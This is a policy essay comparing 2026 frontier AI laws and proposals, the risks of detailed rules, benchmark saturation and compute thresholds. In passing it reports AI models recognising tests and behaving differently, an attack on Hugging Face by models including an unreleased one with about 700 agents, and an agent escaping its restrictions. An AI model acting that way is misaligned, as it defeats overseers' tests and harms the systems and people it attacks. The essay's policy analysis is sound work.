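On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft federal bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to a company's records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, would oversee the system. The audit and transparency duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

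Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in place. It would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement. Democrats won both houses in November, which may help Trahan's version in the Congress that meets in January.

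In its June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argues that AI is advancing too quickly for transparency alone to be enough. It proposes that developers also publish regular reports on their overall risk, hire an independent evaluator to review them, and protect their whole development environment against outsiders and their own staff. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

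Anthropic later gave members of Congress a draft bill based on this framework. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review developers regularly and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. To stop a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of catastrophe.

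In 2024 Anthropic opposed most enforcement before harm occurs and predicted that prescriptive rules might suit the industry in two or three years. That period has begun, and Anthropic now wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe, but it still doesn't want the law to prescribe specific safeguards.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that would build on the three state laws and require annual audits and security for model weights. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain what it had done about them.

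OpenAI proposed that companies report critical incidents involving "deployed" models. Read literally, this wording would exclude attacks by unreleased models, and one of the models that broke into Hugging Face six weeks later was unreleased. But OpenAI's plan also calls for regular outside assessments of how companies use and monitor powerful models internally, so the government might learn of such dangers that way.

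### How prescriptive are these duties?

The table sets the vetoed bill and the current laws beside the proposals.

| Law or proposal | Who is covered | Main duties | Who writes the safety standard | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Reasonable care, protocol, tests, shutdown capability | Developer, subject to a court's view of reasonable care | Annual auditor, Attorney General | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if harm or imminent threat |
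| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, most duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow framework, report risks and incidents | Developer | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, with more detail and faster incident reports | Developer, subject to any state rules | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
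| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, above $500 million revenue | Framework, reports, annual audit from 2028 | Developer | Independent auditor, Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | General-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate and reduce systemic risk, secure models, report incidents | Developer, guided by the Act and an expert-drafted code | European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
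| China's generative AI standard (in force) | Generative AI services offered to the public | Filter data, keep keyword lists, pass numerical tests | National standards committee | Provider or hired assessor, then the internet regulator | Refused registration or suspended service |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft (June 2026) | Frontier developers above $500 million revenue | Framework, risk disclosures, audits every six months | Developer | Licensed auditor, CAISI | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
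| Anthropic's proposals (2026) | Above 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending | Tests, framework, risk reports, security, outside evaluation | Developer | Registered evaluator, Commerce Department | Fines tied to worldwide revenue, possible block on a model |
| OpenAI's blueprint (2026) | Large frontier developers, no figure given | Tests, framework, security, annual audit, CAISI evaluation | Developer, with CAISI standards for assessments | Auditor, CAISI | Unspecified |

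Most American duties that concern safety itself are management-based. A company must have a plan for dangerous capabilities, but it decides which capabilities are dangerous and what to do about them. None of the three state laws sets a pass mark for a safety test or requires a particular safeguard.

Their disclosure rules are much more prescriptive. SB 53 lists what a report on a new model must contain, including the languages the model supports, and sets deadlines in days and hours. An official can check these requirements without knowing anything about AI safety. Such detailed rules carry little risk of entrenching a bad safety practice, because they govern what a company tells the public and the state.

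California gives its officials a smaller role than management-based regulation usually does. They don't approve a company's plan and have no routine right to inspect its operations. New York's office could become more active, and Illinois will require regular outside audits. The federal draft would go further, requiring two audits a year and full access.

California's fines are also small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the California maximum of $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million. If delaying a major release would cost such a company more than $1 million a day, it could save money by breaking its own framework and paying the fine, unless the Attorney General could prove many separate violations.

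## How can a detailed rule make AI development more dangerous?

A detailed rule makes AI development more dangerous only if it stops a developer from taking a better precaution or makes somebody less careful. Otherwise, a rule that does no good may only waste money. The added danger could arise in six main ways. Several have caused trouble in other fields, but the case against detailed rules in AI still rests mostly on argument. Critics also warn that regulation may drive development abroad or fall under the influence of the largest companies, but those dangers don't depend much on how detailed the rules are.

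### Critics who want fewer rules and critics who want better ones

Some people who warn about detailed rules oppose most AI regulation. Broughel (2023), in *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, criticizes "Ready! Fire! Aim!" lawmaking and prefers "regulation by markets", in which companies fix problems to protect their money and reputations. Broughel would accept regulation where existing law is inadequate and markets have failed substantially, but only after a regulator had proved that the problem was real and usually systemic. Regulators will rarely be able to prove this about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Broughel also cites Adam Thierer, a prominent opponent of most technology regulation, on the "pacing problem", which is that technology tends to change faster than law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that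 the future needs protection from law.

Many safety researchers share the fear of bad rules but still want regulation. Schuett and colleagues urge governments to build their own expertise quickly. Winter and Bullock, in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, study what happens when lawmakers regulate something easy to measure because they can't measure what they care about. They don't reject such rules outright. A speed limit, for example, catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but is still worth having.

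Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports some regulation but warns that it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things" when a technology is advancing rapidly. His company would have to obey those rules. Frazier (2026) quotes the remark with approval in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*. Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas, wants most AI to be free of special rules. Frazier also wants AI laws to require data on whether they work, and to expire unless legislators renew them.

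If a better draft would remove a danger that these critics describe, the danger is a reason to revise the law but a poor reason to have none.

### Rules that outlast the practice they name

Lawmakers usually prescribe whatever method seems to work when they write the law. If engineers later find a better method, or the old one stops working, companies must still use the old one until somebody amends the law. This may take money and staff away from the better method. The problem arises only when the technology changes faster than the law and the law's wording rules out substitutes.

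Winter and Bullock give the example of a US law on home recording. In 1992, Congress expected digital audio tape recorders to become common household appliances, so it wrote elaborate rules for them, including royalties on each machine. The law's definition of a digital recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the law didn't cover it, which meant the law had become useless in about six years.

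Frequent updates don't always keep a detailed rule effective. In 1991, the US government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. It raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. But by the late 1990s buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine would have worked. The government kept the measure until 2006.

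Both laws failed to achieve their purpose, but neither shows that an outdated rule made anyone less safe than no rule would have. The American AI safety laws provide no direct evidence either, because they name hardly any safety methods that could go out of date. Still, a law that named one method of monitoring AI models could keep developers relying on that method after it had stopped working.

Winter and Bullock recommend that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text, review it regularly and let agencies update it quickly. They acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether statements of purpose work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. A simpler fix is to let a company use any other method it can show works at least as well. But the regulator then needs enough expertise to judge the company's evidence, and prescriptive rules are attractive partly because they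 require less expertise.

### A benchmark that lasted 14 months

Tests of AI models can go out of date even faster than safety methods. In July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 extremely hard mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Suppose a legislature had written a law that month using the score as a sign of general capability. A developer whose model scored 50% would have to hire outside evaluators before release. At 90%, the developer would also have to keep the model's weights on machines with no internet connection.

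On California's timetable, the law would have been signed in September 2025 and taken effect in January 2026. On June 12, 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of the test with 43 problems. The update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). Officials would then have had to decide which version the law meant. Choosing the original would require companies to use a test with known errors, while choosing the latest version would let a private organisation change companies' legal duties without a vote.

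The errors might also have prevented the law's strictest precaution from ever applying. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answers in the key, a perfect model would have scored 58%, and no model could have reached 90% by answering correctly. The actual share for Tier 4 may have been different, because Epoch's 42% covers all the tiers and not every error would make a correct answer count as wrong.

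In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated because it could no longer separate the strongest models. The earlier score came from the original set, but the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 21 of the original 50 problems were unusable, that score would have been only about 9% on the rest. The law would now put Astra and a far more capable successor in the same top category. If it had New York's start date of January 2027, it would have taken effect about four months after the test stopped being useful.

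Tests of practical work have had a similar problem. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. If a law had imposed special duties on models with time horizons of 40 hours or more, regulators would have had no reliable way to tell whether those duties applied to this model.

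Correcting a measurement can also move a model across a legal threshold. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. In March, METR corrected its method and cut the values for recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). A full 20% cut would have brought Opus 4.5 down to 256 minutes. If a law had required special precautions above 300 minutes, it could have stopped requiring them for Opus 4.5 even though the model hadn't changed.

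The short lifetimes of these tests are well documented, but no American or European law ties duties to either one, so any harm from such a law is hypothetical. A legislature can avoid most of that harm by naming the capability of concern in the statute and letting a regulator choose and replace the tests. The statute should also specify what happens when no test works. If the stricter duty applies whenever a model is too capable for the test to measure, developers have a reason to pay for better tests. If the law exempts such a model until someone proves that it exceeds the threshold, developers benefit from the lack of a test.

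### Europe's wait for technical standards

A law can also depend on details that nobody has written yet. The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants and AI used as a safety component in certain products. The Act states these duties in general terms, and European standards bodies were supposed to write standards that turn them into technical steps. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

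In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties because of the "delay of standards and other support tools" (quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2025). The European Union's final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the same reason and adds that national governments had been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for checking compliance. Together, the two delays had made compliance more of a burden than lawmakers expected.

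Neither reason for the postponement was that AI had changed too much for the duties to fit, so the delay is poor evidence that technology moves too fast for law. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that the proposal was part of a wider package meant to simplify digital regulation and support innovation, so there may have been other motives. The Commission also proposed dropping a prescribed common plan for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, which would give businesses more flexibility.

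The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. Those duties now start on December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports. The delay is 16 months for standalone systems and 12 months for products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the law rolled back nothing that already applied. Frontier developers' duties were already in force, so they were not delayed.

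Job applicants and others will therefore wait longer for protection, though whether the delay has harmed anyone is unknown. The Commission's proposal would have let it start the duties earlier once it judged that adequate standards or guidance existed, with six months' notice for standalone systems and a year for products. This would have tied the duties to the availability of tools for meeting them, but the start date would also have depended on how quickly the standards bodies worked. Lawmakers could instead have kept the original date and let companies meet the general duties by any adequate method until the standards arrived, but companies would then have faced more of the uncertainty and cost that the postponement was meant to spare them.

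### How companies pass a test and miss its purpose

If a company must pass a test to sell its product, it has a reason to improve its score in the cheapest way it can. When real improvements are expensive and the test is predictable, the cheapest way may not make the product any safer. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Schuett and colleagues cite the scandal as a stark example of how companies can exploit rules.

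Companies have also designed AI chips around a legal limit. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified two of its chips to stay within the rules and sold the new versions there. The modified chips were lawful for most of a year, until the department closed the gap in October 2023. The case shows that companies will design around a precise limit, but it involved an export law, and it is less clear that they would do so at the expense of safety tests.

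*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that AI companies have organised their entire development pipelines around benchmarks and safety audits. A safety test, like any other target, could become a less reliable measure when companies optimise for it. As a hypothetical example, a provider covered by China's standard for generative AI could train its model on the questions in its own test bank. The model would then reach the pass mark more easily, even if it still gave bad answers to other questions.

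A company can also miss the purpose of a rule by following it too exactly. US guidance on hiring discrimination treats it as a warning sign if an employer hires applicants from a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the majority group. If an employer hires 50% of majority-group applicants, for example, a rate below 40% for a protected group would be a warning sign. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that software that strictly enforces the 80% figure may produce something like a quota, which can conflict with discrimination law.

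A regulator can make a test harder to game by keeping some questions secret, changing them often and running the test itself. It can also punish companies for defeating the test's purpose. The Commerce Department showed that officials can move quickly when it waived the usual 30-day wait for its 2023 chip rule, which took effect less than a week after the announcement. Gasser et al. accept that replacing a worn-out test helps, but they object to treating each failure as an isolated technical fault. If companies keep learning the answers, regulators have to plan for every test to lose its value and watch for signs that this has begun.

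### What people infer from a pass

When a model passes an official test, people can become less careful. The company may release the model more widely, a customer may skip its own checks, and a regulator may turn its attention elsewhere. This adds danger only if the test misses something important and people relax more than the result justifies.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a compulsory test stops seven of them and passes every safe model. Three dangerous models then get through instead of ten. But if companies then drop other safeguards, so that each dangerous model does four times as much damage, those three do as much harm as 12 would have done before, and the public is worse off than it would have been without the test.

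When a test catches fewer dangerous models, a smaller increase in the damage from the others can cancel its benefit. Recent models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. If this let nine of the ten dangerous models pass, an increase of just over 11% in the damage from each of those nine would cancel the benefit.

In the working paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that audits and certificates give a false sense of control, and that the companies with the most resources for compliance may also be the best at keeping up appearances. This is plausible, but Paz offers no measurements. Other industries have learned to distrust long lists of requirements. US nuclear regulators, for example, moved towards broader principles after detailed rules had failed to prevent major accidents. False assurance can also arise without a legal test. OpenAI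 left some of its models' activity unmonitored without any law requiring it to do so.

A law can limit the danger by stating that passing the test doesn't excuse a company from its general duty of care, so a company that ignored other evidence of danger would still be liable. The published result can also list what the test did not cover, which would tell a careful customer more than a certificate of safety.

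### When a reporting duty discourages testing

A company can report only the problems it knows about. If every discovery leads to a fine or a delay, the company may test less or keep its researchers from writing down what they find. This can happen only when reporting problems hurts the company, it can decide how hard to look for them, and outsiders are unlikely to find them.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw, which would cost the company $30 million if nobody found it. A search costs $1 million and is certain to find any such flaw, and a repair costs $4 million. Finding the flaw would therefore save $26 million, so a search has an expected benefit of $5.2 million, and the company searches. Now suppose a rule requires the company to report any flaw it finds, and a report costs it $25 million in penalties and lost business. Finding the flaw would then save only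 $1 million, so the expected benefit of a search falls to $200,000, which is less than the search costs. The company stops searching, and outsiders may suffer from a flaw that it would otherwise have repaired.

The closest example in AI is Anthropic's old pledge to pause, which gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. But the pledge was voluntary, and having the incentive doesn't prove that Anthropic acted on it. California's reporting duty began only in 2026, so there has been little time for evidence to accumulate. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI looked for other incidents and disclosed them, which is some evidence against the concern. However, the attack was already public, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole affair secret.

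California has already removed part of the problem by exempting deception in tests designed to provoke it, so researchers can run these tests without creating a legal incident each time a model deceives them. New York's deadline can start before a developer is certain, so a company can't delay by avoiding a formal conclusion. Neither provision helps much if the company never looks for flaws. A law can require a minimum amount of testing as well as reports, give outside evaluators access, and reduce the penalty for flaws that the company finds and repairs itself. In the example, a penalty of more than $800,000 for failing to search would restore the company's reason to look.

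### Work that takes safety staff from other work

Few people can design a good test for biological weapons risk or work out how an AI agent escaped its restrictions. A rule may make a company less safe if complying with it takes these people away from more useful work. This happens only if compliance requires their particular skills and the company can't hire more people like them.

Anthropic made an argument of this kind when it objected to the 72-hour reporting deadline in SB 1047, but this was a prediction from a company with an interest in lighter duties. European lawmakers have since found AI rules more burdensome than they expected, and softened a requirement that companies ensure their staff understand AI. But the burden falls on thousands of businesses that build or use AI, many of them small. The EU's reasons contain no evidence that this burden drew safety researchers away from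 more important work.

Badly chosen duties can also waste users' attention. Frazier describes proposals in Utah and Washington that would require AI companion services to remind people, sometimes every hour, that they are using AI. Frazier suggests that people may learn to ignore both the reminders and important warnings. Because this is only a possibility, Frazier also wants legislators to collect data on what the reminders achieve.

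For a frontier developer, the staffing argument is a weak objection to paperwork but a stronger one to technical duties. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue can hire lawyers to fill in forms, but it can't quickly hire 20 more experts in dangerous capabilities. If several governments each require a slightly different test, the same few people may have to run them all. Governments can avoid this by accepting the same report, as New York partly did when it copied much of California's law. They can also require only a short notice within days and leave the full analysis until the emergency is over. A company may also respond to a demanding law by moving engineers from product work to safety, which would add to its safety staff.

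### The same blind spot everywhere

If a law requires every developer to use the same method, they will all miss the flaws that method misses. Schuett and colleagues note that specific rules give companies little incentive to develop new ways to comply, so a company that might have caught those flaws with a different test has less reason to invent one. This risk is still hypothetical in AI, and developers may come to share blind spots even without a law, because they train similar models in similar ways and read the same research.

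Whether variety makes the public safer depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose five developers each use a method that has a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw. If they all use the same method, there is a 20% chance that all five miss it. If they use different methods that fail independently, that chance falls to about 0.03% (0.2⁵). At least one developer will then almost certainly find the flaw, and if it warns the others, they can repair their models.

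But if the company keeps its discovery to itself, variety can be worse. With five independent methods, the chance that at least one company misses the flaw is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, compared with 20% when they all use the same method. If one dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe, the public would be safer with the shared method. The comparison also assumes that the methods are equally good. A careless company left to choose its own might pick a much worse one, which a compulsory method would prevent.

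The argument about blind spots is therefore strongest against a rule that forbids other methods, and weak against one that sets a minimum. A law could require one common test, so that no company falls below a known standard, and a second test that each developer designs itself. To get the benefit of variety, the law would also have to make developers tell their competitors about serious flaws, which they may be reluctant to do.

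## Can a legal threshold pick out the dangerous systems?

A law that imposes duties on AI developers has to specify which developers must comply. Nobody can yet measure directly how dangerous a model is, so legislators rely on something easier to measure, which in most frontier AI laws is training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can observe.

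### Why laws count operations

Developers allocate computing power before training begins, so they can usually tell in advance whether a model will cross a compute threshold. EU law relies on this. According to Mishcon's *Recital 112*, which reproduces part of the AI Act's preamble, a company should notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's threshold. A capability test could not give such early notice, because it needs a finished model. A high threshold also avoids burdening small firms. Toner and Fist noted in 2023 that the most compute-intensive models already cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. They also expected new capabilities to appear first in these models, which are therefore the ones a regulator would most want to examine.

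President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. California, New York and Illinois use the same number, while the EU's threshold is a tenth of that, 10^25. Neither number corresponds to a known level of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research shows models above 10^26 to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of California's vetoed SB 1047 mostly defended 10^26 as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

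The European threshold is also less rigid. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can consider the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*. The American state laws do not treat a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations as a frontier model, regardless of how dangerous it is.

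Developers and regulators can even dispute which operations count towards a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for the main training run, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data. The EU counts all three, which gives 1.1 × 10^26. California's definition includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention artificial data, so the developer could argue that its total is only 8 × 10^25. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether failed training runs should count, and what happens when a model keeps learning after release. Legislators can answer these questions, but each state may answer differently, and companies have a reason to favour whichever answer keeps them below the threshold.

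### How the line drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25, is

log 10 ÷ log g years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 7 months |

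The table gives a range because estimates disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate of two to six times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of three to 60 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' benchmark results with their training compute and release dates. Its central estimate was six times a year, but other versions of the calculation ranged from no improvement to 50 times.

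Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains depend heavily on the size of the model. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. For models trained with only 10^16 operations, the ten-year gain may have been just 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year. Most of the measured gain at larger scales came from the move to the transformer, the design that today's language models use. A threshold might therefore work for years and then suddenly fail when somebody finds a better design.

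*The Closing Window* warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Such a chip can perform very roughly 10^21 operations in six months. If the computation needed for a given capability fell steadily by a factor of six each year, the chip could train a model with a capability that needs 10^26 operations today in 6.4 years' time. If it fell by a factor of three each year, this would take 10.5 years. It would take longer if efficiency gains are smaller for small models.

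More models are crossing the threshold as developers use more computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power used to train the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. A company that trains with a tenth of the leaders' computing power, and increases it at the same rate, will pass any fixed threshold about 17 months after them. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above 10^26 will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

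Whether the threshold should move up or down depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants to watch the most advanced models has to raise it, or its staff will spend their time on models that are no longer unusual. A regulator that wants to control a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, has to lower it as models with that ability become cheaper to train. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, mixes up the two purposes. It directs the regulator to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to take improvements in efficiency into account, but it allows the regulator only to raise the thresholds. If dangerous models became cheap to train, Congress would have to pass another law to lower them.

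The European Commission must amend its threshold when technology requires it, and can raise or lower it. In California, a state department must recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

### Capability that training compute doesn't measure

A developer can also get a powerful model from a small training run by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. The computing power used to train the stronger model doesn't count towards the new model's total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation and the reuse of existing models could let developers reach comparable capabilities while staying below a legal threshold. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original run.

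Computing power can also improve a model's answers while the model is in use. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering. It usually does better with more time to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold regimes imposes a duty based on computing power used this way. A limit on one model's training also doesn't account for how many copies run together, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

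Later models confirmed that a more capable model doesn't always use more training compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model. A law with a threshold between the two would have covered only the weaker model. Compute still has some use as a criterion, since the largest training runs now probably exceed 10^26 operations and the companies behind them are the ones regulators most want to monitor. But a model below the threshold may be as capable as one above it.

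### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the size of the developer the main test. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, where an internal failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. By contrast, a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

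Much of the danger from an AI developer also comes from how it runs its business. It may fail to guard a valuable algorithm or to notice a saboteur on its staff. It may combine models that are less dangerous apart, such as a capable agent that lacks secret knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Rules for the whole company can cover all these risks. They also avoid arguments about when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or using.

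These are good reasons to write duties for whole companies, but lawmakers still have to decide which companies to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could select companies by a compute threshold and then regulate everything those companies do. California enacted a similar law two months after their paper appeared.

Proponents of applying the threshold to companies' spending argue that budgets change more slowly than training methods and are easier for legislators to follow. This argument holds if the aim is to monitor the leading companies, whose budgets are rising. But efficiency gains make a spending threshold less effective too. If a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to develop today and $100 million two years later, the companies that develop it then may fall far below the threshold.

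A company could try to escape the threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to disregard such arrangements, and that the trick would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. The three state laws count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. An independent partner is harder to deal with, because if a cloud company gave a developer free computing power in return for a share of later profits, the developer's own spending might look small.

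The more serious objection is that dangerous models may come from companies well behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. They suggest separate rules if only a few such companies exist. If there are many, Ball and Ramakrishnan would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they worry that limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty. California's legislature acknowledged the same gap in SB 53, writing that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need another law. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that each increase in scale brings a smaller benefit, so developers with little money may eventually catch up. If so, compute and spending thresholds will fail together, because both single out the developers that use the most resources.

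### Revenue, spending and direct tests of capability

The revenue test in the state laws is fairly easy to check and shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to what the company is building. Research spending is a better guide, although outsiders can't easily see a private company's budget.

A capability test checks for the danger directly. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes starting with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million a year in training costs, then adopting a definition based on capabilities once CAISI can help the regulator write a workable one. Such a test would have to stay useful for longer than benchmarks like FrontierMath. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that, like some reporting duties, it would give companies a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities.

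### Four developers

Suppose four developers each build a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The first is a leading laboratory. The second is a small company that distilled its model cheaply from another developer's. The third is a well-funded start-up that works in secret and sells nothing. The fourth is a mid-sized company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download (an open-weight release).

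| | Leading laboratory | Distilled model | Secretive start-up | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $20 million | None | $300 million |
| Annual AI research spending | $15 billion | $30 million | $2 billion | $400 million |
| **Test: above 10^25 FLOP** | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| **Test: above 10^26 FLOP** | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
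| **Test: revenue above $500 million** | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| **Test: research spending above $1 billion** | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| **Test: dangerous capability** | Caught after training | Caught if anyone tests it | Caught if it admits testers | Caught, perhaps after release |

Every test covers the leading laboratory, which would find most of them hard to avoid without shrinking its business. But it might keep one powerful model below a compute threshold by shifting computation from training to use. Toner and Fist compare this to bank customers splitting large payments into sums below $10,000 to avoid a reporting rule.

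The start-up shows how much depends on whether a law joins its tests with "and" or "or". Its model took more than 10^26 operations to train, so California would require it to report critical incidents and forbid it to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But with no revenue it wouldn't have to write a safety framework, and if it never released the model, it wouldn't have to publish a report on it. The FRONTIER Act would lower the revenue threshold for a framework to $50 million over three years, combined with $1 billion in AI spending, but a company with no revenue would still be exempt. Anthropic's proposal would cover the start-up, because above 10^25 operations it would apply to companies with either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. ARI's would too, if at least $100 million of the start-up's budget went on training. But to enforce either proposal, the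 government would have to know that the start-up exists. Toner and Fist suggest that cloud providers check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, which would help the government find the start-up unless it owned its machines.

At 4 × 10^25 operations, the open-weight model is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model in California. Anthropic's lower threshold also wouldn't cover it, because the model's developer is too small to meet either of the accompanying financial tests. Someone who downloads the model could remove its safeguards with less than 4 × 10^23 further operations, and no one could recall the copies. If the original model were above 10^26 operations, California's rule could instead cover harmless modifications, because it counts the original training run as well as later changes. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law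 Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether New York's similar wording covers them. A small firm that made a harmless adjustment might need legal advice.

Only a capability test catches the distilled model. New York's original RAISE Act counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself, but the legislature removed that clause in March 2026. The clause wouldn't have covered this developer anyway, because the Act's main duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. It may be easier to act against distillation at its source. Anthropic proposes that frontier developers have a way to report distillation attempts to a government agency, so duties on the leading laboratory could make the small company's work harder, though not if the company had copied an open-weight model.

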